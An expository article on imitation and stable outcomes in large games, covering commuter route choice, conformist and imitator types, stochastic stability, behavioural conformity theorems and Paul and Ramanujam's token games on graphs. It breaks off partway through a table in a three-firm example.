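# Large games with many imitators: how player types shape which outcomes are stable

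## Large games, player types and imitation

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Its classic results concern players who work out which choice serves them best. People in crowds often copy what somebody else did instead, which takes less effort. Paul and Ramanujam (2010), in *Imitation in Large Games*, ask which outcomes are stable when a game has very many players and a large part of them copy. They also ask whether these are the outcomes game theorists would have predicted if every player had calculated. Both answers depend on which types of players are in the game and on exactly how the imitators copy.

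### A thousand commuters

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, introduces large games with the example of commuters choosing a path through a road network. In a very small network of this kind, a thousand people might drive from the same suburb to the same town every morning, each choosing between two actions, route A and route B. Route A is a motorway that takes 10 minutes plus 40 times the share of drivers on it, so 10 minutes when it is empty and 50 when everybody uses it. Route B is a country road that takes 30 minutes whatever the traffic. A player's payoff is a number measuring how well an outcome suits her; here, it is the negative of her travel time.

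This is a large game, meaning that it has so many players that one player's choice has little effect on most others, and payoffs depend mainly on the action shares, the fractions of players who choose each action. If a single driver moves from B to A, everyone on A loses 2.4 seconds, whichever driver it is. In *Logical dynamics in large games*, Ramanujam contrasts a game of 50 players with one of 50,000 and doubts that players can strategise in the same way in both, since outcomes in the larger game depend on the fraction of players choosing each move rather than on which player made which move.

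The drivers also have overlapping objectives, meaning their goals are neither identical nor directly opposed. Each driver cares about her own journey, but many of them benefit when traffic is well spread out. In chess, by contrast, one player's win is the other's loss.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. With 400 cars on the motorway, A takes 26 minutes and is the best response, but with 600 it takes 34 minutes and B is the best response. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only her own. In terms of shares, this means that every action in use has a payoff at least as high as any other action's. The drivers are in equilibrium when they split evenly and both roads take 30 minutes. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only her own choice.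 With 510 drivers on A, the motorway takes 30.4 minutes, so nobody can save more than 24 seconds by switching, and for most purposes the town is in equilibrium.

The traditional explanation of how drivers arrive at such a split assumes that players understand the whole game and correctly anticipate each other. Sandholm thinks this is too much to expect when there are many players. A commuter would have to forecast the choices of 999 strangers, which she can avoid by copying another driver. Paul and Ramanujam defend copying on roughly the grounds that, for a player with limited time or computing power, the effort saved by copying a well-informed player may make up for what she loses by it. They also concede that if every player copies another, the whole population can settle on a highly inefficient outcome, a phenomenon economists call herd behaviour.

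### What players want and how they choose

The word "type" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. It can refer to what a player wants (her payoff function) or how she chooses (her rule for turning what she sees into an action). Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, sort players by payoff function alone, since everyone in their model follows the same copying rule. Paul and Ramanujam's imitator types instead specify whom to copy and when.

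Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) uses both meanings of "type", since its players differ in their payoffs and in how they decide. In one of its examples, the members of a community repeatedly decide whether to stay enrolled for a free flu shot. The community has four payoff functions, and 69 per cent of its members are imitators, spread over all four. An imitator and a neighbour who calculates the best choice may therefore have the same payoff function and still act differently.

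An optimiser chooses a best response to what the other players do or are expected to do. An imitator copies an action observed in another player, and the imitator share is the fraction of imitators in the population. When there are only two actions, the two main types of optimiser are conformists, who prefer an action when enough others take it, and nonconformists, who prefer it when few enough others do. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) gives the example of technology markets, where conformists invest in common products to avoid risk, nonconformists develop rare ones in the hope of a monopoly, and imitators follow the firms that earn most.

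"Enough" has an exact meaning. Let action A pay a player *a* against someone who plays A and *b* against someone who plays B, and let action B pay her *c* and *d* in the same two cases. If a share *x* of the population plays A, then A pays *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*) on average and B pays *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*). A is at least as good as B when

(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*) *x* ≥ *d* − *b*.

Dividing by the bracket gives a threshold, τ = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*). If the bracket is positive, the player chooses A whenever *x* is at least τ, and she is a conformist. If it is negative, she chooses A whenever *x* is at most τ, and she is a nonconformist. For the commuters, *a* is −50, *b* is −10, and *c* and *d* are both −30. The bracket is therefore −40 and the threshold is one half, so a driver who optimises on these roads is a nonconformist.

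Conformists differ from imitators, although both end up doing what others do. A conformist considers how many people have adopted an action because that number changes her own payoff. If her threshold is 0.8, she will turn down an action that 70 per cent of the population has adopted. An imitator can copy an action that is bad for her. If the quickest commuter in town lives beside the motorway entrance, someone on the far side of the suburb who copies her by taking the motorway may well arrive later than before.

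A population with several of these types need not behave like an average of them. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* compares populations in which everyone learns the same way with populations of mixed learners, and the mixtures can produce outcomes that could not be predicted by studying each way of learning separately.

### Rules for copying

Under imitate-the-best, a player copies the action that earned most in the last round. She has to know who did best, which may take a lot of information in a large population. Some models therefore let her observe only her neighbours.

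Proportional imitation requires less of players. A player looks at one other player, drawn at random, and copies only if that player earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The size of the difference matters when payoffs are risky. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 nine times in ten and loses 100 the tenth time. If players simply copy anyone who did better, a safe player who meets a risky one switches nine times in ten, while a risky player who meets a safe one switches only once in ten. The risky action therefore spreads, although it pays far less on average. Under proportional imitation, the pull towards risk is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the pull back is 0.1 × 101 = 10.1, so the safe action spreads instead. Paul and Ramanujam credit the economist Karl Schlag with the general result: in his model of repeated sampling, proportional imitation attains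 the highest average payoff, while plain "imitate if better" may not improve payoffs. In a large population, proportional imitation also leads to the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory.

When actions are quantities, such as how much to produce or contribute, a player can choose the average of the others' quantities, without considering payoffs. A player can also copy a particular player. Paul and Ramanujam's examples include an imitator who copies player 1 for three moves and player 4 from then on, and another who copies player 2 as long as player 2 earns the most and otherwise copies player 3.

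### Everyone on route A

Suppose that one morning all thousand commuters take the motorway, and the journey lasts 50 minutes. The country road would take 30, so each of them has a better choice and the situation is far from a Nash equilibrium. But if they are all imitators, nothing will change. Each sees only motorway drivers to copy and takes the motorway again the next day. Nobody discovers that the country road is faster, because nobody is using it.

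A population state is a list of the action shares at a given moment, and a rest point is a state that the players' rules leave unchanged. The state in which everyone plays A is a rest point of imitation but not a Nash equilibrium. More generally, *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) proves that, under a broad class of copying rules, an action that no one uses at the start is never used. The equilibrium that imitators can reach is therefore one of a smaller game, which contains only the actions already in use. When everyone uses the same action, the state is trivially an equilibrium of that smaller game.

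How much this matters depends on how robust such states are. Sandholm reports that under gradual, payoff-guided imitation a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium cannot be stable. If one explorer takes the country road, other drivers will sooner or later copy her 30-minute trip. He adds that the escape is slow. In the commuter example, this is because a driver who samples one colleague at random has at first only about one chance in a thousand of picking the explorer.

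The word "gradual" matters here. Suppose 400 drivers are on the motorway, which then takes 26 minutes, and all thousand drivers follow imitate-the-best at the same moment. Everyone sees that A was quicker and takes it. The next morning all thousand cars are on A and there is no one on B to copy, so the population is stuck in the bad state. If the same drivers revised one at a time, they would drift to somewhere near the even split.

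The rest points and the Nash equilibria also coincide again when players occasionally try an action at random, whether or not anyone else is using it, and keep it if it gives a higher payoff. In *Learning to play approximate Nash equilibria in games with many players*, Cartwright (2003) obtains a related result, that a population of boundedly rational players who combine imitation with what he calls innovation can learn to play an approximate equilibrium.

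### Three meanings of "stable"

A "stable" outcome can mean one that no one wants to deviate from (a Nash equilibrium), one that the population returns to after a disturbance, or one that survives when players occasionally make mistakes. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) uses the Stag Hunt to distinguish these three meanings. In this game, players meet in random pairs and each hunts either hare or stag. Suppose a hare hunter earns 2 whatever her partner does, and a stag hunter earns 3 if her partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise.

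No one wants to deviate when everyone hunts hare or when everyone hunts stag. There is also an equilibrium in which two thirds of the population hunt stag, because a stag hunter then earns 3 with probability two thirds, for an average of 2, the same as a hare hunter.

A rest point is stable, in the sense of return, if the population returns to it or stays near it after a small disturbance. The mixed equilibrium is unstable. With one stag hunter too many, stag gives a higher payoff than hare, so others switch and the population moves towards everyone hunting stag. With one too few, it moves towards everyone hunting hare. The two uniform states are stable. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) contains the theorem that, for populations that follow the replicator equation, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Not every Nash equilibrium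 is stable, as the mixed state shows. An equilibrium can be unstable even when everyone plays the same action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two players get 2 each if both choose the first of two actions, and 1 each otherwise. If everyone chooses the second action, nobody gains or loses by switching alone. Once two players have drifted to the first action, they do better whenever they meet, and the action spreads.

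Suppose now that each hunter usually plays a best response but occasionally picks an action at random. Mistakes can then eventually move the population out of any state. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the chance of mistakes goes to zero. With 30 hunters, it takes about 10 simultaneous mistakes to upset a population in which all hunt stag, and about 20 to upset one in which all hunt hare. For a small mistake probability ε, the probabilities of these upsets are of the order of ε¹⁰ and ε²⁰, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although everyone would earn more if all hunted stag. If the stag's value rises from 3 to 5, the all-stag state becomes the harder one to upset, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

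Sandholm records the objection that the wait for an upset may be absurdly long. If all 30 hunters revise once a day and choose at random one time in a hundred, ten simultaneous slips from stag to hare would take longer to occur than the universe has existed. Survival under mistakes is a sensible prediction only where upsets happen reasonably soon, for instance where players respond to a few neighbours and one slip can spread along a chain.

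The outcome also depends on the players' rules. Sandholm notes that when players go by how well they did relative to others, long-run behaviour need not resemble a Nash equilibrium. The classic results about which conventions survive mistakes rely on a certain asymmetry in how players update. Newton (2021), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*, proved that a mixed population has this asymmetry as long as each player's rule does.

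### Proofs, simulations, experiments and field data

When individuals copy the highest earner, a small population may never settle, and the share playing A can keep fluctuating forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated a population with six payoff types at sizes of 40, 80, 160 and 320, a hundred times each, and recorded the highest and lowest share of A-players in the last stretch of every run. The gap between them narrowed as the population grew, as it did in an example with ten types and up to 1,048 players. They then proved the general result that the fluctuations in the shares vanish with probability one as the population size tends to infinity. The proof assumes two actions and a well-mixed population, in which everyone plays against everyone and anyone can copy the top earner. Because the proof concerns a limit, the simulation is probably the better guide for a population of 40.

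Neither laboratory experiments nor field data can establish that people copy as the model assumes. Experimenters can test for copying directly, because they set the payoffs, decide what each participant sees, and can design situations in which a copier and a calculator would choose differently. But their groups are small and their sessions short. Field data come from crowds of the right size with real stakes, although the researcher controls neither payoffs nor information, so two neighbours who both avoid the motorway on the same day may have copied each other or heard the same announcement about roadworks.

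## Equilibria in which similar players act alike

Copying can be consistent with self-interest, even though it kept a thousand commuters on a crowded motorway. In *Social Conformity and Equilibrium in Pure Strategies in Games with Many Players*, Wooders, Cartwright and Selten (2002) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a game with enough players has an approximate equilibrium in which the population divides into a limited number of groups of similar people who act alike. A player who copies the others in her group could gain at most ε by acting differently.

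### Attributes and societies

Wooders and colleagues describe each player by her attributes, a point in a space of possible characteristics. Her attributes determine her payoff function and anything about her that matters to other players. A single set of rules, which they call a pregame, gives the payoff from each action to a player with any attributes, depending on how many players of each kind choose each action. Any list of players then defines a game. Because the same rules apply to 50 players or 50,000, Wooders and colleagues can prove results that cover all the large games a pregame generates.

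*Behavioral Conformity in Games with Many Players* (Wooders, Cartwright and Selten, 2005), a later version of the work, divides attributes into two kinds. Crowding attributes directly affect other people, while taste attributes affect only the player who has them. On a road, the size of a driver's vehicle is a crowding attribute, because lorries take up more room than cars and other drivers care how many are on their route. Her liking for the view is a taste attribute.

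In this framework, a large game has many players and meets a condition that Wooders and colleagues call global interaction. Under this condition, if only a small fraction of players change their actions, the other players' payoffs don't change much. They add a continuity condition, under which a small change in players' attributes changes payoffs only slightly when all actions are held fixed.

A society is the set of all players whose attributes lie in a given convex region, provided they all choose the same action. Anyone whose attributes lie between those of two members is therefore also a member. A single player can be a society, so in the worst case there are as many societies as players.

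### An example with two societies

Suppose a thousand players have tastes *t* of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Action A gives a player a payoff of *t* minus the share *x* of players who choose A, and action B gives 0. A could be going to a beach that people like to different degrees and that everyone likes less when it is crowded.

A player does best with A when her taste is above *x*, the share of players on A. In equilibrium, *x* must equal the share of players with tastes above *x*, which is 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/2. The 500 players with tastes above 0.5 choose A, and the least keen of them earns 0.001. The player at exactly 0.5 stays away because joining would raise the share to 0.501 and leave her with −0.001. There are two societies, with the border at *t* = 1/2.

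Only one split works because large games in which an action's payoff falls as more people choose it generally have a single equilibrium, as Milchtaich (2000) proved in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*.

An approximate equilibrium can split similar players into many societies. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the 200 players with tastes from 0.401 to 0.600 alternate, one choosing A and the next B. Half the population still chooses A, and nobody can gain more than 0.1 by switching, but there are now 202 societies. The theorem concerns whether a more orderly approximate equilibrium also exists.

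### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a fixed rulebook has finitely many actions and meets the conditions above, and that at most *B* players share exactly the same attributes. Then for every ε > 0 there is a number *L* such that every sufficiently large game has an ε-equilibrium in pure strategies (each player picks one action instead of choosing at random) with at most *L* societies. *L* may depend on ε and *B* but not on the number of players, so the average society must eventually grow with the population, and people who are not especially alike end up doing the same thing.

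John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which players may choose at random, and the proof starts from such an equilibrium. Wooders and colleagues divide the attribute space into small regions and replace each player's random choice with one of the actions she was choosing between. They choose these actions so that, in each region, the number of players taking each action differs from its expected value by less than the number of available actions. With two actions, the difference is less than two players per region, a negligible share of a large population. Payoffs therefore change little, and since each player was indifferent between the actions she was mixing, the one she is assigned is still nearly best.

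Next they line up the players within each region and reassign the same actions in order, so that everyone on A stands together, then everyone on B. People in a region are nearly interchangeable, so each loses little from the change. In the beach example, sorting the 200 alternating players reduces the 202 societies back to two. People with identical attributes may still stand on both sides of a border between two blocks. Wooders and colleagues move them all to one side, which changes the actions of only a few players at each border, because at most *B* of them are identical.

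The number of societies is then at most the number of regions times the number of actions. This bound is loose. For the beach with ε = 0.1, the proof uses about 90 regions and so allows about 180 societies, though two are enough. A smaller ε requires smaller regions, which raises the bound.

### What the conditions rule out

Having many players does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies without global interaction. Suppose that a thousand people play matching pennies in 500 separate pairs. In each pair, one person wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser in each pair would gain 2 by turning her coin over, so no ε-equilibrium in pure strategies exists for any ε below 2, however many pairs there are. Suppose instead that 101 matchers each play against all 101 mismatchers, and each player's payoff is her total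 winnings divided by the number of players. If each side splits 51 to 50 between heads and tails, nobody can gain more than about 0.01 by switching.

The number of societies depends on continuity. If people in odd-numbered houses strongly prefer A and those in even-numbered houses strongly prefer B, the equilibrium is easy to find, but a street of a thousand houses has a thousand societies because neighbors act differently.

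The limit on identical players excludes the commuters. All thousand commuters have the same payoff function, and in equilibrium half of them take each road, so no border in attribute space can separate the motorway drivers from the rest.

Even when all the conditions hold, players need not act like the players most similar to them. With a single taste, as in the beach example, most of them do. But Wooders and colleagues also describe a population made up of pairs of near-twins, one slightly better at producing one good and the other slightly better at another. It is reasonable for the twins to specialise in different goods, and a single line through the attribute space can then separate every player from the one most like her.

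None of this assumes that people enjoy fitting in. Wooders and colleagues add that motive in an example where 50 people prefer dressing down and 50 prefer dressing smartly. Without social pressure, there are two societies. With enough pressure, everyone dressing smartly becomes an equilibrium, because a person who prefers casual clothes gets a payoff of 3 by conforming and 2 by dressing down. Everyone dressing down is an equilibrium for the same reason. Wooders and colleagues list only these two equilibria under strong pressure, but with their payoffs the original split also remains an equilibrium, because people in each half have enough others dressing the same way.

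### Fewer societies and a continuum of players

The 2005 version assumes that payoffs are linear in tastes, as the beach payoff *t* − *x* is, and gives a bound on the number of societies that does not depend on ε. With linear payoffs, the people who prefer A for any given crowd lie on one side of a point, or of a line or plane if there are several tastes, so they form one society.

Carmona (2007), in *Intermediate Preferences and Behavioral Conformity in Large Games*, found that the argument works under a weaker assumption than linearity. Roughly, he assumes that if two players prefer A to B, so does everyone whose attributes lie between theirs. The attribute space can be any bounded, convex set (with a technical condition on measurability), and payoffs may jump as attributes change. He starts with a continuum of players, infinitely many people who each have no effect on the action shares,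 so he can work with exact equilibria. When attributes are spread smoothly, he can rearrange any equilibrium into another with the same action shares and one society for each action in use. With several crowding types, the same argument applies to each type separately.

In one of his examples, people commute over two bridges, one of which has a better view. They differ in how much they care about the view and about congestion. In equilibrium, three quarters of them take the scenic bridge. A person takes it if the weight she gives to the view is at least half the weight she gives to congestion, so the border between the two societies is a straight line.

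If many players share the same attributes, Carmona uses a weaker kind of conformity, in which players strictly inside a region must act alike but those on its border need not. The commuters meet this condition if the border runs through the attributes they all share, but then the condition doesn't restrict any of them. Carmona also extends his results to large finite games, where the equilibria are again approximate.

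In the original proof, the bound grows with the number of strategies, and everyone in a society has to do the same thing. *Conformity and Bounded Rationality in Games with Many Players* (Cartwright and Wooders, 2003) gives a bound that does not depend on the number of strategies. It also allows a society to assign roles, so that one member of a household cooks and another mows the lawn while both follow the same norm.

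### Reaching the equilibrium

An existence theorem does not show that imitators will reach the equilibrium. In the beach example, imitators who all start on B stay there, like the commuters on the motorway, although the keenest of them would gain almost 1 by going to the beach. Wooders and colleagues say they have not dealt with learning. They conjecture, though, that a population should not circle forever around an equilibrium in random choices but should eventually be drawn to an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies, since there is always one nearby.

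Cartwright (2003), in *Imitation and the Emergence of Nash Equilibrium Play*, studies the learning itself. In each round a player either imitates or innovates, each with positive probability. When she imitates, she copies the highest earner in a fixed reference group that includes herself, however small the difference in earnings. Under proportional imitation, the size of the difference would matter. When she innovates, she switches to an action that would have earned her more than ε extra in the last round, if there is one. This need not be the best such action, so innovating takes less calculation than finding a best response.

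The process can stop only at an approximate equilibrium where nobody sees a higher earner doing something different. It may also never stop. In one of Cartwright's examples, a player watches two neighbours who do not watch each other. When she plays B, the neighbour playing A earns the most, so she copies A. Then the neighbour playing B earns the most, so she switches back to B, and the cycle repeats forever.

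To exclude such cycles, Cartwright assumes that the population consists of closed circles whose members all watch each other and nobody else. Copying alone then always settles down, whatever the game, because each circle adopts one action. To show that the whole process reaches an approximate equilibrium with probability one, he also assumes that the game is large, that the members of a circle are similar, and that circles do not get bigger as the population grows. In addition, whenever a group at least as big as a circle changes its actions and everyone in the group ends up better off, the total payoff of the population must rise.

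The argument starts from a state where every circle has settled on an action but one player could still gain more than ε by switching. Sooner or later she switches while everyone else is imitating. The others in her circle are so similar to her that they earned within ε/3 of her payoff before the switch, and her switch changes their payoffs by less than ε/3. She now earns the most in her circle, so the others copy her. Because the circle is a tiny part of the population, their joint move changes payoffs by less than another ε/3, and every member ends up better off. By the last condition, the population's total payoff has also risen. It can't rise forever because there are finitely many states, so every starting point has a route to an approximate equilibrium, and the process eventually follows such a route.

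Cartwright concedes that real networks are unlikely to consist of perfectly closed circles, though he thinks many come close. The condition on total payoffs is probably more restrictive. He notes that it can fail when firms compete by choosing quantities, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because small losses to many people add up. It also fails in the beach example. If 400 people are at the beach and a circle of ten with tastes near 0.47 joins them, the ten gain about 0.06 each, or 0.6 in total, while the 400 lose 0.01 each, or 4 in total.

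The players in the beach example still reach an approximate equilibrium, because a different total can replace the sum of payoffs. This total adds up the tastes of everyone on A, then subtracts 0.001 for the first of them, 0.002 for the second and so on. Whenever a player switches to her own advantage, it rises by exactly what she gains, so the earlier argument still applies.

When no such total exists, the population may keep moving. In Cartwright's *Learning to play approximate Nash equilibria in games with many players*, every row player meets every column player in a game like matching pennies, and players observe only their own side. The game has approximate equilibria in which about half of each side plays each action. But when most column players choose A, the row players move to A, which makes B better for the column players, so they switch to B and the row players follow. This cycle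 may never end, even though players both copy and innovate, which counts against the conjecture of Wooders and colleagues, at least for this way of learning.

### When copying helps

Copying can also bring players to an equilibrium that they would miss by calculating. In another of Cartwright's examples, two players, Row and Column, each have four actions. The table lists every combination of actions except those in which both players get nothing.

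| Row plays | Column plays | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | C | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | 0 |
| C | B | 10 | 10 |
| D | B | 20 | 0 |
| D | D | 100 | 100 |

Suppose that both start with A. Column can improve only by moving to C, after which Row can improve only by moving to B. Column then returns to A, and so does Row. Players who always choose a best response repeat this loop and never reach the outcome that pays them 100 each. If they sometimes copy, Row will eventually see Column earning 1 with C and copy it. That earns her nothing, but it breaks the loop. Column can now earn 10 with B, Row can then earn 20 with D, and Column's best reply is D, which gives them 100 each. Row's copying was a mistake in itself and helped only because it led the pair to a state that best responses would not have reached.

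Combining copying with innovating can also do harm. In a companion example, play settles down when players only copy or only innovate, but it may not when they do both. Column switches from A to B to earn 2 instead of 1, then sees Row earning 3 with A and copies her by switching back to A, and the cycle can repeat.

The benefit is easier to see in a large population. Suppose everyone uses an old technology, which pays 1 when everyone has it, and a new one would pay 2 if everyone adopted it. One pioneer earns 2 from the new technology even as its only user, but anyone else who switched alone would earn almost nothing. If players only innovate, the pioneer switches and nobody follows, because nobody else would gain by switching. Imitators see that she earns the most and copy her, and once they all have, everyone earns 2.

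These imitators do well by copying somebody whose payoffs differ from theirs, which Cartwright's convergence theorem does not allow. Wooders and colleagues worry about the opposite result, in which people may judge similarity by race, religion or neighbourhood when ability and interests matter more for their payoffs. If people copy others on that basis, the population can settle in a stable state that is not an equilibrium. Their example is a bright boy from a poor part of Liverpool who copies the local football hooligans, although he could have become a rocket scientist.

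## Games on graphs with optimisers and programmed imitators

In Cartwright's model, every player sometimes copies and sometimes looks for something better. Paul and Ramanujam instead divide the population into optimisers, who plan ahead, and imitators, whose copying rules are simple enough for a small machine to follow. Stable outcomes can then be studied by computation, because an algorithm can work out from the game and everybody's rules where play will end up.

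### Moving a token for ever

Players in this model move a token around a finite graph, a set of positions joined by arrows. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the arrow that the token follows next. Every arrow is labelled with a move, and all players choose from the same list of moves, so one player can copy another's move. At least one arrow leads out of every position, so play never ends.

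In Paul and Ramanujam's example, three firms, A, B and C, take turns producing a batch of product *a* or product *b*. The graph has six positions, and the preferences they give the firms are consistent with each position recording the choice just made. A moves the token to position 3 by making *a* and to position 4 by making *b*. B's choice then moves it to 5 or 6, and C's choice moves it to 1 or 2, where it is A's turn again.

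Because the graph is finite, an endless play must visit some positions infinitely often. Computer scientists call the set of these positions a Muller set. If all three firms make *a* for ever, the set is {1, 3, 5}. If A alternates between the products while B and C always make *a*, it is {1, 3, 4, 5}. Each player ranks plays only by their Muller sets, so what happens in the first thousand batches makes no difference. Paul and Ramanujam think this suits the study of copying, since an imitator's early losses need not affect the eventual outcome. Players' rankings may partly agree.

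An optimiser has a finite memory whose state changes with each move she observes. Her own move depends on that state and on the token's position. For instance, A needs only two states to alternate between *a* and *b*.

An imitator also has a finite memory, and each memory state determines which player she copies. On her turn, she repeats that player's latest move. If the position does not allow that move, she makes a fallback move that depends only on the position. One of Paul and Ramanujam's imitators copies player 1 for two moves, then player 2 for one move, and then repeats this cycle.

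These machines react only to moves, which makes it hard to model another of Paul and Ramanujam's examples, the imitator who copies player 2 for as long as player 2 earns the most. Players in this model earn payoffs only from a complete infinite play, so the imitator has no earnings to compare along the way. Schlag's proportional rule, by contrast, uses payoffs that players see in every round. Paul and Ramanujam acknowledge that their machines specify whom to imitate but not why.

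### Monkey chess

An imitation equilibrium is a combination of strategies for the optimisers in which none of them gains by deviating while the imitators keep following their machines. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no imitator could do better by giving up copying.

Paul and Ramanujam illustrate the difference with what chess players call monkey chess, in which Black copies White move for move. White plays e3, Qf3, Qg3, Nf3, Kd1, Be2, Re1, Nc3 and Nb5, and Black mirrors each move. On her tenth move, White's queen takes the pawn on c7 with the support of the knight on b5, and Black is checkmated. (A finished game of chess fits the model if the token stays at the final position for ever.)

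White's plan is an imitation equilibrium, because she is the only optimiser and cannot do better than win. But the two players' strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because Black could have done better. From the third move on, the queens face each other with only empty squares between them, so on his ninth move he could have exchanged them and avoided the mate.

In some games, a copier is much safer. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, studied repeated games in which two players have the same actions and payoffs, and one always repeats the other's last action. They proved that even a very sophisticated opponent cannot beat the copier if the game is an exact potential game, but can in every other game of this symmetric kind. In an exact potential game, a single function of the players' actions changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whoever switches,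 like the total in the beach example.

This is because each action in an exact potential game has a fixed number, and a player's lead in any round is her action's number minus her opponent's. Since the copier always plays the opponent's previous action, the differences cancel from round to round. Suppose two people contribute to a fund that benefits both equally, so that whoever gives less comes out ahead by the difference. An opponent who gives 10 and then 0 leads the copier by 10. The copier then gives 0 too, and to gain on the copier again the opponent must first give 10 alone, which cancels her lead. Rock-paper-scissors is not an exact potential game, and the opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats her own last move.

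### Building the imitators into the graph

Paul and Ramanujam prove that every token game has an imitation equilibrium, whatever machines the imitators use. They first build a larger graph, in which each position combines a position in the old graph with the current state of every imitator's machine. Where an imitator is to move, the old position and the state of her machine determine her move, so only one arrow remains. Positions where an optimiser is to move keep all their arrows.

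The next step is to give all the imitators' positions to a single dummy player. Only one arrow leads out of each of her positions, so her preferences do not matter. The optimisers rank sets of new positions as before, ignoring the machine states.

This leaves an ordinary game among the optimisers and one powerless player. Paul and Simon, in *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games*, had already proved that such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses finite memory. They create an artificial end to the endless game, then work backwards from it as one might solve noughts and crosses. To do this, they keep a record that lists the positions in order of their latest visits, with a marker where the current position stood in the list before this visit. Once play has settled, the longest stretch behind the marker contains exactly the positions that the token keeps visiting.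 Only finitely many records are possible, so one must eventually repeat. Paul and Simon treat that repetition as the end of the game, value it by the loop it completes, and then find the best move at each earlier point.

The last step is to take the strategies back to the original game. An optimiser there has to know the state of every imitator's machine. She can track these states in her own memory because she knows how the machines work and sees every move. If she could gain by deviating in the original game, she could make the same moves on the enlarged graph, where all her arrows remain, and gain there too, which would contradict the equilibrium found by Paul and Simon.

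The theorem guarantees less than one might want from a stable outcome. In an example from Paul and Simon, player 1 can stop the game or pass. If she stops, she gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If she passes, player 2 can stop or pass the turn back. If he stops, player 1 gets 2 and he gets 1. If they pass for ever, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2.

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stops at once because she expects player 2 always to pass. If she passed instead, player 2 would have reason to stop, since otherwise she would stop on her next turn and leave him with 0. But if he is going to stop, she should pass, and if she always passes, he should never stop. No pair of strategies in this game remains an equilibrium after every possible history. An imitation equilibrium may likewise depend on strategies that prescribe actions players would not want to take if the situation arose.

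### Where play settles

Once the optimisers have also chosen their finite-memory strategies, their memories can go into the graph too. Exactly one arrow then leads out of every position, so only one play is possible. The token eventually returns to a position it has visited before, with every player's memory in the same state as on that visit, and then repeats the same cycle for ever.

Paul and Ramanujam prove that three questions about such a game are decidable, meaning that an algorithm always finds the answer.

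1. *Does play settle on a given set of positions?* The algorithm follows the token around its cycle, removes the memory states and compares the positions that are left with the given set.
2. *Which copying patterns survive?* A pattern, which they call a subtype, is a part of an imitator's machine within which she can keep moving from state to state for ever. The algorithm checks which states her machine passes through during the cycle. If she copies player 1 for three moves and player 4 from then on, only copying player 4 survives. If she copies A until some firm makes *b* twice in a row, and B after that, the answer depends on what the others do. Only the pattern can die out, while the imitator herself stays in the game, however badly she does.
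3. *How much worse off is an imitator than in equilibrium?* The algorithm uses Paul and Simon's method to compute a Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which nobody has to copy. It then checks whether the imitator ranks that outcome above the one she gets. Since preferences here are only rankings, the answer does not include an amount.

The algorithm can answer the first two questions by playing the game out, but the size of the enlarged graph makes this difficult. If the original graph has 6 positions and each imitator's machine has 4 states, the enlarged graph has up to 24 positions with one imitator, about 6.3 million with ten and about 10⁶¹ with a hundred. Play need not visit all of these, but it may take a long time to repeat. For example, if five imitators' machines count moves in cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, they all return to their starting states together only after 2,310 moves.

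Finding equilibria takes far longer. Paul and Simon's method may need as many as (*m* + 1)! records for a graph with *m* positions, which is 5,040 for 6 positions and about 10²⁵ for 24. They concede that the running time is not encouraging. A fast general method seems unlikely, since Hunter and Dawar proved in *Complexity Bounds for Muller Games* that even deciding who wins a Muller game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.

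Large populations are more manageable if they contain only a few types, where a type is a rule for choosing. Two imitators whose identical machines start in the same state and react to the same moves will always be in the same state, so one machine can stand for both. Ramanujam (2018) uses this idea in *Large games and population protocols* to represent 1,000 players of two types by pairs of states, instead of the lists of 1,000 states that the full product would need.

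The shortcut works only if the current state and the observed move always determine the next state. Converting a machine that lacks this property can make it exponentially larger, so the conversion pays off only when each type has enough players. For *n* players, *t* types and *k* available choices, Ramanujam's condition is

*n*/*t* > 0.693 · *k* · π(*p*),

where *p* is the number of states in the largest machine before conversion and π(*p*) is the number of primes up to *p*. With two choices and machines of at most 10 states, the right-hand side is about 5.5, so six players per type are enough.

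### Three firms under low and high demand

In Paul and Ramanujam's example, firm A is large and can switch between products at little cost. B and C are small and must pay for new equipment and raise their prices whenever they change product. A studies the market and releases its product first, so B and C are tempted to copy it instead of doing their own research. Suppose A alternates between *a* and *b*, and B and C copy its latest choice. The token visits 3, 5 and 1 when A makes *a*, and 4, 6 and 2 when A makes *b*, so play keeps cycling through all six positions.

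When demand is low, A prefers this full set to any smaller one. B and C prefer outcomes in which they can stick to one product, and rank four of them above all other smaller sets:

| Positions visited for ever | What the firms make | Rank for B | Rank for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | all make *a* | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5 | A makes *b*, B and C make *a* | 2 | 2 |
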